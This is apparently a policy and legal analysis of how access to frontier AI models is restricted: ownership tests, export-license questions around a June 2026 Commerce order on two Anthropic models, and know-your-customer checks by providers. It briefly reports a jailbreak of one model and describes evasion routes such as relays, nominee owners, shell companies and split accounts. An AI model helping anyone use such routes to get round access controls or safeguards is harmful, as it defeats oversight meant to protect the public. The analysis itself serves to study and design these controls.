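An ownership test needs a method for counting stakes held through other companies. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore firm, and unrelated investors own the rest of both. Multiplying the stakes gives the parent 36% of the firm, well under half. That is the share of the firm's profits the parent would receive if both companies paid out all their profits.

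But the parent can outvote all other shareholders in the holding company, which can in turn outvote all others in the Singapore firm. A tier-by-tier majority test takes account of this control. It counts the holding company as Chinese because its parent owns more than half of it, and then the Singapore firm as Chinese because the holding company owns more than half of that firm. The difference between the methods grows with each tier. With four tiers of 51% holdings, multiplying the stakes would give the parent less than 7% of the bottom company, although the parent could still appoint its management.

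Multiplication is sometimes the stricter method. Suppose the parent owns 40% of the Singapore firm directly and 40% of a holding company that owns the other 60%. Multiplication gives the parent 40% plus 24%, or 64%. A tier-by-tier test counts only the direct 40%, because the parent has no majority in the holding company. If a single outside investor owns the rest of the holding company, that investor controls the firm even though most of its profits belong to the parent. The tier-by-tier method therefore suits the concern that Beijing can compel a company's owners, while multiplication better measures who profits.

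BIS adopted the tier-by-tier method in its affiliates rule of September 2025, also called the 50% rule. The rule extends restrictions that BIS already applies to companies on certain lists, chiefly the Entity List, which names foreign parties that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Selling a listed company the items specified in its entry requires a license. Before the rule, these restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS had listed those too. BIS worried that listed companies could create foreign subsidiaries faster than it could list them.

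Under the rule, a foreign company is restricted if listed companies together own 50% or more of it. The Federal Register gives an example in which listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C. Their stakes add up to 50%, so C is restricted and subject to the stricter of its two owners' license requirements. If C owns half of company D, D is restricted as well.

Suppose two Chinese companies each own 30% of a Singapore firm. Whether a rule covers the firm depends on whether the rule adds the stakes together and on which owners it counts.

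| Owners of the Singapore firm | BIS affiliates rule, when in force | Anthropic's majority test |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese parent with 60% of a holding company that has 60% | Restricted if the parent is listed | Barred if counted by tiers, but not if multiplied; the announcement doesn't specify |
| Two Chinese companies with 30% each, both listed | Restricted, at 60% together | Probably barred |
| The same two companies, only one listed | Not restricted, but a warning sign | Probably barred |
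| The same two companies, neither listed | Not restricted | Probably barred |
| One Chinese company with exactly 50% | Restricted if the company is listed | Not barred by the majority test, though perhaps by the wider wording on control |

The entries for Anthropic are marked "probably" because its announcement refers to ownership by "companies". The plural suggests that stakes are added together, but Anthropic does not state this. If two private citizens of China held 30% each, Anthropic would presumably have to rely on the wider wording about control, because they are not companies. OFAC's 50% rule explicitly adds together the stakes of people and companies whose property it has blocked.

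The BIS affiliates rule depends on whether a company's owner is named on certain lists, while Anthropic's rule depends on where the owner is based, so an unlisted Chinese owner matters only under Anthropic's rule. The affiliates rule does not cover the 1260H list, so even if it had been in force in July 2026, it would not have applied to a Singapore subsidiary because its parent was on that list. The rule also applies only to items subject to the EAR, and whether hosted access is such an item is disputed.

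National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes two further limits. The rule is based on ownership, so a listed company that owns 49% of a firm and controls it through board seats does not automatically bring the firm under the rule. The rule also covers only foreign entities, so it would not apply to a listed company's subsidiary in Delaware or to the US shell companies that some resellers of Claude reportedly set up.

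### The affiliates rule in December 2026

The affiliates rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and BIS suspended it six weeks later, on November 10, as part of a trade truce with China. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) described the delay as one of the main US concessions after President Trump's meeting with President Xi. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earth minerals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless extended.

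Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September 2026 that the truce would run for two more months, and BIS then extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to match. The rule is therefore not in force in December 2026, but it will return after January 10, 2027 unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS has not repealed the rule, has yet to consider the public comments on it, and hasn't indicated whether it will change the text.

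Sellers' duties during the suspension are less clear. The rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to BIS's guidance for exporters. If a seller knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, the seller must resolve the question, get a license or find an exception before selling. Crowell & Moring says this duty continues during the suspension. That seems doubtful, because the suspension also covers the part of the regulations where Red Flag 29 appears, and National Law Review treats the red flag as something to prepare for by January. Both advise sellers to start mapping their customers' ownership now.

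Relying on governments for an ownership test has a weakness, because a government can trade the test away. Washington gave up the rule in exchange for minerals, and National Law Review expects it to remain a negotiating tool. A provider's ownership policy doesn't depend on trade talks in this way, but the provider can change it at any time.

### Harmless firms and cheap registration

The main objection to ownership tests is that they exclude firms that have done nothing wrong. A Singapore game studio might have a Chinese majority investor that never asks to see its code. If the investor held 51%, Anthropic would refuse the studio, while a similar studio with 49% Chinese ownership might be accepted. OpenAI's position avoids this by admitting some such companies and monitoring what they do.

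The usual reply is that a test based only on where a firm is registered is far too easy to evade, as the shell company experiment by Findley and colleagues suggests. Ownership is harder to change. If the Singapore firm were worth $10 million and its parent owned 60%, the parent would have to sell shares worth $1.1 million to get down to 49%. It would be paid for those shares, but it would lose the future profits on them and possibly its control of the firm.

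However, the parent could get around an ownership test more easily by selling to a friendly investor or putting the shares in the name of a nominee who secretly holds them on its behalf. BIS seems to have anticipated this, since it treats a large minority stake or overlapping board members as a warning sign that calls for further checks, and it asked for comments on whether the threshold should be below 50%. A lower threshold would catch more of these arrangements but also more harmless firms.

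Whether an ownership ban justifies its harm to innocent firms depends mostly on how well monitoring would work instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 Chinese-owned firms in third countries want access and ten of them would misuse it. A ban shuts out the 990 harmless firms but stops only five of the ten, because the others get access through a relay or a nominee. Monitoring stops four and shuts out no harmless firms. If each harmless firm lost $10,000 by using a worse model, the ban would be worthwhile only if the one additional case of misuse it prevented would have done more than $9.9 million of damage. If monitoring stopped only one of the ten, the ban would prevent four additional cases, and the threshold would fall to about $2.5 million per case.

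Large-scale distillation of a frontier model could plausibly do that much damage, but ordinary use of a coding assistant could not. This is a reason to apply a strict ownership test to the most capable models and a looser one to the rest. The known cases don't show how well either approach works. OpenAI allowed users affiliated with Alibaba and later cut them off for suspected distillation, so its monitoring detected suspicious use, though perhaps only after they had collected what they wanted. Anthropic's ban didn't prevent large-scale distillation if its accusation against Alibaba is correct.

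An appeals procedure could reduce the harm to innocent firms. Under the affiliates rule, a restricted subsidiary may ask BIS for an exclusion if it poses no significant risk of diverting goods to its listed owner. The request will probably be refused, because the committee that decides must be unanimous to modify an Entity List entry, although it can add a company by majority vote. Any department on the committee, such as Defense or Energy, can therefore block an exclusion. BIS expected only about 30 requests a year from affiliates of companies on the Entity List. Anthropic mentions no appeals procedure in its announcement. A provider could offer one without waiting for several departments to agree, for instance by giving the game studio access to older models if it discloses its owners and lets the provider review its use.

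## Deciding whether access needs an export license

Export law can require a BIS license even for a customer the provider would gladly accept. Suppose a software company in Seattle buys access to a frontier model through a cloud platform. One of its engineers is a Canadian living in Seattle on a work visa, and another works from Toronto. To determine whether their use requires a license, the company's lawyer has to ask whether the EAR cover the model and whether using it over a network is an export. If it is, the lawyer also has to work out who the exporter is and whether an engineer inside the United States counts as a foreign recipient. Between 2009 and 2014, BIS mostly answered that remote use didn't require a license. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view of two Anthropic models, while the older answers stayed on BIS's website.

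### Items and exports

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and a hosted model doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Its weights are a file that someone can copy and send abroad, and BIS has classed such files as technology. The working model is harder to classify because it combines the weights with the software and chips that turn a prompt into an answer. Lawyers at Mayer Brown write on Mondaq that the law defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. They believe the June order may have been the first time Commerce treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has been there since at least 1996 and can't have referred to anything like Claude.

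A model's answer could also be a controlled item, whether or not the model is. Helping the engineer in Toronto with a billing page would not involve anything the EAR control, but giving her unpublished instructions for making a controlled aircraft part might require a license. The EAR generally exclude published information, so an answer that repeats a textbook should not need one. A provider could hardly check what each answer describes and who receives it when it supplies millions of answers a day.

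BIS first considered remote use when a company asked about renting out computing capacity, on which customers could store data or run programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reason, that the seller does not ship or transmit "any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) answered another company's inquiry about online stores where customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. This service is closer to a hosted model, because the seller supplies the software as well as the machine. DeButts (2014) reports that this use did not require a license either.

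On this reasoning, the engineer in Toronto receives answers from the model but no part of the model itself. The reasoning works well for accounting software, but less well when the danger lies in what the service can do for its user. A foreign intelligence service looking for weaknesses in American software could get what it needs from the answers alone. That is a good reason to control remote use, but it doesn't settle whether existing law already does so or Congress would have to change it.

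### Cloud platforms and foreign employees

If remote use is an export, someone has to be the exporter. Under the older opinions, according to DeButts, a cloud company is not the exporter of transfers that its customers initiate. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) notes that this makes the customer responsible for compliance. If the Seattle company stored controlled drawings on Amazon's servers and its Toronto engineer downloaded them, the Seattle company would be responsible for the export.

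When the same company buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the exporter could be Anthropic, which sells the model, Amazon, which runs it, or the Seattle company, which gives its engineer the login. The older opinions don't settle which one it is, because they rest on the premise that nobody exports the software at all. Copying the weights to a data center abroad is different, because a file crosses the border. The exporter would then probably be whoever sends the copy, which on Bedrock could be Amazon.

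Whether the Canadian in Seattle receives a deemed export depends on whether anyone releases technology or source code to her. If she only sends prompts and reads the answers, the older reasoning suggests that nobody has. The case for a deemed export is stronger for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic, because he may work with the weights or the source code. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so an employer can't tell from a passport alone whether it needs a license.

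### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once wrote a rule specifically for frontier models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support cyber attacks and mass surveillance.

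The control had its own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which tells an exporter which restrictions apply to an item. The number was 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology). According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations, including any training after the first stage. A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that total. Sending such weights to any country required a license. BIS would normally have approved applications for a group of favored countries and for companies headquartered there, and refused the rest. The rule exempted certain foreign employees.

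A control on weights would have affected a cloud platform that wanted to place a copy of them in a foreign data center. It would not have stopped the engineer in Toronto from using a hosted model, because she never receives the weights.

Developers never had to comply with the rule. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, records that it took effect on January 13, 2025, but gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether that announcement counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The text stayed in the EAR, unenforced, for another year.

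The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed ECCN 4E091, Commerce's only published control on frontier models, on November 19, 2026, through its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control is gone, along with a companion provision that extended it to some weights produced outside the United States. Commerce had abandoned the control more than a year before deciding that it urgently needed one on frontier models.

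### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, they are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and DW described it as mostly restricted to vetted organizations from the start.

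Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS can use such a letter to tell one company that a named transaction now needs a license. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Citing a copy of the letter, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

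Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. According to Mondaq, Anthropic considered it technically infeasible to block only foreign persons at such short notice.

That seems plausible, since an internet address doesn't reveal citizenship or immigration status, and many people used the models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order could cover automated systems that sent requests to Fable 5 on a foreign employee's behalf, even if the employee never logged in to Claude.

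Even an accurate check for foreign persons would have left Anthropic at risk of breaching export law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people in the United States used the model and 4% of them were foreign persons. A check that was right 99% of the time would still let through 4,000 foreign persons and turn away 96,000 Americans. Because liability under export law is strict, each of those 4,000 could have put Anthropic in breach. Shutting off access for everyone was the only quick way to ensure that no foreign person could use the model.

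Anthropic announced the removal for "all users", which should include those on Amazon's and Google's platforms, but its statement doesn't describe what the platforms did. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any supplier was still sending traffic to the two models through managed services or secondary platforms. This advice suggests that lawyers were not sure a letter to Anthropic would immediately stop every intermediary. If a platform ran its own copy of the weights, Anthropic needed either a technical means of switching it off or the platform's cooperation.

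### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). According to Mondaq, Anthropic described these partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

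The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for a few days the public could not use it, even though approved organizations could use the version with fewer safeguards. This makes sense if Commerce trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted safeguards that someone had reportedly bypassed.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had in return committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. A promise this general would be hard for an outsider to check.

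Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Sources disagree about whether this also applied to Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July that the agency had "partially reversed the restriction", which could mean that organizations outside the approved list still needed a license for Mythos 5. But Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected customers before any order, so the public could not have used it in July even without a license requirement. The continued limits on Mythos 5 are therefore weak evidence that the government's restriction remained in force.

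Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also limited at first, but it didn't require a license. Mondaq describes a developer that showed new models to the government before releasing them on June 26. It doesn't name the developer, but the dates match OpenAI's. At the government's request, the developer first offered the models to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The developer called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability within weeks.

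The procedure resembled one in an executive order President Trump issued on June 2. Under that order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and help choose trusted partners for early use. After June 12, the procedure may not have been truly voluntary. Developers had just seen Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon, which gave them an obvious reason to agree. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this procedure, according to S&P Global.

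### Two incomplete legal grounds

According to Mondaq, the June 12 letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

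Each ground supports only part of what Commerce did. Section 4817 could in principle support a worldwide control, but it requires an interagency and public notice process. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to act quickly and privately, but it concerns particular countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq calls its use for every foreign person in the world unprecedented.

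Kessler's testimony dealt with only one of these problems. He said that BIS had held no interagency review and didn't need one, because is-informed letters don't go through the same process as license applications. He may well be right about section 744.22(b), but he didn't explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817 without the notice that the House members asked about.

The government has a reasonable argument for the worldwide scope. If relays can pass a request from China through an account in Indonesia, a license requirement for China alone would be easy to evade, and the risk of diversion exists wherever Anthropic sells. The same argument is a weaker reason to bar a Canadian engineer in Seattle. BIS might think she could pass answers to a foreign intelligence service, but an American colleague could do the same.

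Both grounds also depend on remote use being an export. The stronger objection to this comes from the older advisory opinions, in which BIS interpreted its own regulations and on which companies relied for years. Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, which raises doubt about whether BIS already had this power in June. But the bill has not become law, and it is weak evidence of what an older law means, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have.

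A court could settle the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Now that Commerce has lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, the model Legion used, a judge may find the case moot, which would leave the legal theory untested until Commerce used it again.

### Speed, reach and missing reasons

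The letter's main advantage was speed. A published rule would have taken at least weeks, and that delay might have mattered if the models could have helped a foreign intelligence service. The letter also acted on the provider, which supplied every intermediary. Once Anthropic had withdrawn the models everywhere, even the intermediaries with the weakest controls had no access to sell, so barred users could not get the models by another route.

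This protection harmed every lawful user, including hospitals, small firms and people who defend networks. It also covered only two models. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. If other public models could do the same, as Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could, a determined attacker lost little on June 12. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but the government could have responded with test results.

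Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such evaluations. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from an evaluation. The House members had asked whether other models, including ones with open weights, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Without answers, another developer can't tell which of its own models might be subject to an order or how to avoid one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told a Republican critic that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

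BIS could publish a standard without giving up speed entirely. Mondaq suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know which models needed a license. But such a threshold is difficult to write for a jailbreak, because the danger may depend on one weakness in one version of a model. As a workable compromise, BIS could keep the letter for emergencies but be required to publish its reasons, and the conditions for lifting the order, within perhaps two weeks. Anthropic could probably accept something similar, since it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

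### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no general rule requires a license to use a hosted model. The table compares the current position with BIS's older opinions and the June 12 order, as each would apply to one of Anthropic's two models.

| Situation | BIS opinions, 2009–2014 | June 12 order | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Toronto sends prompts to a US server | No export | License needed | No general license requirement |
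| Canadian on a work visa uses the model in Seattle | No export unless she receives technology or source code | License needed | No general license requirement |
| Provider copies closed weights to a data center abroad | Not covered | License needed | ECCN 4E091 no longer applies, but embargoes and end-use limits may |
| Foreign data center uses US chips to serve Chinese companies | Renting out computing capacity is not an export | License needed | License needed above a threshold of computing power |

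The government's other measures on frontier models are voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the June executive order as a voluntary regime for government scrutiny of models before release. It says the White House turned to a lighter approach, which the president called "self-policing", with the accord that six technology companies signed in September. Neither the order nor the accord requires a license. An adviser could reasonably tell the Seattle company that both engineers may use Fable 5, but should add that BIS could change this with a single letter.

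The remote access rule affects hosted models indirectly, by controlling chips in foreign data centers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data center's customer uses those chips to train or supply models for companies from China and other restricted countries. Suppose a provider serves a model from a data center in Malaysia to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, which passes the answers on to Shanghai. The chips may need a license if the computing power involved exceeds the threshold. The rule doesn't seem to apply if the provider serves the same model to the same subsidiary from Virginia, because the chips have never left the United States.

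## Checking who the customer is

Ownership bans and license requirements work only if someone establishes who the customer is. Banks call this know-your-customer (KYC). US banks must identify their customers, find out who owns them, keep monitoring them, investigate the risky ones more closely and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. US law places no general duty of this kind on companies that sell hosted access to models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of the procedure since 2025.

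### The procedure step by step

| Step | What it establishes | Cost to honest customers | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect identity details | Who the customer claims to be | A few minutes and some personal data | Details that contradict each other |
| Verify them | That the person or company exists and the applicant may act for it | Trouble for anyone whose ID is damaged or of the wrong kind | An altered document, or a company missing from the register |
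| Find the beneficial owner | Which people own or control the company | Days or weeks of paperwork | A chain of companies that ends without a named person |
| Screen against lists | Whether the company or its owners are under restrictions | Delay for people who share a name with someone listed | A restricted owner who comes to light after approval |
| Ask the purpose | What normal use should look like | Disclosure of business plans | Traffic that doesn't fit the stated purpose |
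| Set the level of access | How much harm a wrong decision can do | Waiting, spending limits or a weaker model | Misuse that a lower limit would have prevented |
| Watch for changes | Whether the earlier answers are still true | Repeated questions and less privacy | A new owner or a jump in volume that nobody reviews |
| Keep records | Which accounts belong together, and why the provider accepted them | Exposure if someone steals the records | Investigators who can't link a closed account to its replacement |

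A company's name is only a claim until someone checks it against a source that the applicant doesn't control, such as a government register. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what a seller of computing power might collect. A company would supply proof of incorporation, its articles of association, its directors' names and a tax number. Each owner would give a birth date, nationality, home address and ID number. The birth date helps the seller tell a sanctioned person from other people with the same name.

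Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If five partners own 20% each, only those with substantial control count, so a provider that asked only about shares could find no beneficial owners at an ordinary small firm.

A customer's stated purpose is hard to check. Egan and Heim concede that a company renting out chips often can't tell what its customers do with them, partly because it promises not to look. A company that hosts a model can check more easily because it processes the prompts. But on a cloud platform, one company may ask about the purpose while another handles the traffic.

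Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that customers can falsify much of their identity data, including internet addresses, but can hardly alter the billing record of how much hardware they used. For hosted access, the equivalent record is the amount of text the provider bills for. A customer can still divide its use among several accounts. Some bank clients split their payments into smaller ones after US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, and a provider that checked only its largest accounts would probably see the same behavior. Providers therefore need records that show which accounts share an owner or a payment method.

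The checks a provider has to make depend on the kind of customer. For an individual, a photo ID and a selfie show that the applicant looks like the person on the document, but not who employs the applicant or who will use the account later. For a company, the provider also has to establish who owns it and whether the applicant may act for it. The customer's own customers are the hardest to check, since the provider never deals with them. The provider can forbid the customer from giving them access, require the customer to check them, or limit what they can reach.

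### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user presents a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. OpenAI had introduced ID checks for organizations a year before Anthropic did. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot with such a check, which may be true of consumer chatbots.

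Anthropic verifies the identity of only some users. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quoted the company as saying that the check applied to a "small number of cases". Anthropic says it can ask for verification when someone opens certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) gives a narrower account of the policy that took effect on July 8. A spokesman said the policy applied to a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave their owners a way to appeal.

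An ID check that follows a flag can stop only the accounts that are flagged. If Anthropic flagged 30% of barred accounts and the ID check stopped 90% of those, it would stop only 27% of barred accounts overall. Checking every user would stop 90%, but Anthropic would have to ask all its honest users for a passport.

An earlier version of Anthropic's page on its identity checks covered only individuals. Anthropic has since added companies, which must supply their legal name, address and registration number, along with a representative's ID. The published requirements don't mention shareholders, although Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies depends on who owns them. Anthropic may look up ownership itself or ask its larger customers separately. If it relied on this check alone, the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company could pass with genuine documents.

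OpenAI's organization verification dates from April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that verification unlocked advanced models on OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current version, in which a customer may have to pass a business check, an identity check or both. In the business check, OpenAI can compare the customer's details with registration or tax records and screen for risk. It may also ask what the organization does and how it intends to use the models. Each individual can verify only one account or organization.

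An applicant who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access it already had, so the check protects only new models and features. A mistaken refusal therefore does less harm to an honest customer, but a barred customer who fails the check can go on using the older models.

### Stronger proof for more dangerous functions

OpenAI requires more evidence from customers who want help with hacking. A person who tests a bank's defenses with the bank's permission may send the same requests as a criminal, and a model with ordinary safeguards may refuse both. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which it now calls Daybreak, relaxes those safeguards for customers it has vetted. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that the program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained more tiers.

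| Access | What the customer gets | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with ordinary safeguards | An account, and verification for some models |
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | An adult with a paid plan, a verified ID and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Blue, company | The same | An application, a company check and OpenAI's own review |
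| Daybreak Red | A specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on more general models, for work such as authorized penetration testing | Normally a company; separate approval, stronger verification and a central login system |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Another specialized model | Red approval plus approval for this model; by default, API access only from listed internet addresses |

The level of access depends on the model as well as the customer. A customer with Blue access gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but needs Red access to get fewer on Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

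According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company applies by filling in a form. Persona contacts the person named on the form to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then decides which tiers to offer. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, so a bank with 5,000 staff might give it to a dozen of them.

Individuals need a security key, which is a small device for signing in. An ID check happens once, but OpenAI can withdraw access whenever the account no longer has a qualifying key. The owner could still lend the key to someone, though it is much harder to steal, or to share among hundreds of strangers, than a password.

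Customers can also reach Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service, but they still need OpenAI's approval. This is an exception to the claim that the weakest intermediary determines the security of the whole. If a reseller or platform checks its customers badly, barred users may still get ordinary access, but not the specialized models, because OpenAI approves customers for those itself. OpenAI also forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for others. This burdens honest security firms that want to use Daybreak in services for clients, and OpenAI refers companies with such plans to a separate partner program.

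Vetting of this kind can still fail. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected and told their owners to reapply. OpenAI didn't disclose in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused them.

### Proposals to make checks compulsory

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require companies that rent out computing power to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but only on customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train the largest models of 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so few customers would have reached the threshold, and the sellers could have afforded to check those few thoroughly. Banks, by contrast, have to check ordinary depositors. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime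 compliance in 2022.

They also drew a lesson about enforcement from US banking. Regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US companies selling computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The secretary could also have set conditions for customers from particular countries. Sellers and resellers would have had to certify their compliance every year (Akin, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*). Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce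 Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the duties could be burdensome and that the proposal's broad definition of infrastructure included proxy services, which forward internet traffic.

The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule would probably not have covered hosted models. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), it applied to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", but someone who sends prompts to Claude is using software Anthropic has already chosen. The rule might still have affected relays, because a foreign operator renting an American server for one would have had to prove his identity to the server's owner.

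In March 2024, Heim and colleagues published a wider plan, arguing that compute providers should protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify customers and cut off those who break the rules. They thought identity checks were feasible for the largest customers, but warned that catching a well-funded impostor might require the kind of investigation banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioned intelligence reports. Their definition of compute providers excluded ready-made model services, although they thought the same measures could help there.

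Commerce doesn't seem to have finalized its proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule paired with it. Part of its legal basis survives, since a March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo still lists the 2021 executive order on which the proposal rested. The same notice records that a January 2025 order revoked the 2023 order on AI.

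Applying any of these schemes to hosted access would be expensive because providers have many more customers. If a full company check cost $500, checking a million accounts would cost $500 million, while checking the 2,000 largest would cost $1 million. It makes more sense to do a light check at sign-up and a full one when a customer wants high volume or a dangerous function, which is roughly what OpenAI does.

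### A company in Dubai asks for high-volume access

Suppose a 40-person company in Dubai wants to spend $300,000 a month on a frontier model, and the provider sells in the United Arab Emirates. Adapting Egan and Heim's list, the provider could ask for:

- proof of incorporation, a business license, the registered address and a tax number
- the articles of association and a list of directors and senior managers
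- shareholder registers for the company and every company above it, with an ID for each beneficial owner
- an ID for the person who opens the account, and proof that this person may act for the company
- recent accounts or other evidence of where its money comes from
- a description of the product, the expected traffic and the countries where its users live
- an explanation of how the company checks those users

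The first thing to examine is the amount requested, which comes to $7,500 per employee per month. If each of the 40 employees used $300 of service a month for coding, the company would need $12,000, or 4% of the $300,000 it wants. The rest must be for a product with outside users, and the company should be able to show contracts with them. If it can't, it may be planning to resell access or to collect answers for training another model.

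Egan and Heim list other warning signs, including unclear funding, internet addresses in a country of concern, and owners or directors with significant ties to one. Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, a Chinese engineer who founded a company after ten years in Dubai has ties to China, but the company may have no Chinese investors. A warning sign should therefore prompt further questions before a refusal.

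| What the provider finds | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Named owners under no restrictions, and contracts that explain the traffic | Approve, and review after three months |
| Genuine papers, but a new company with no customers yet | Limit spending to $20,000 a month until the traffic matches the plan |
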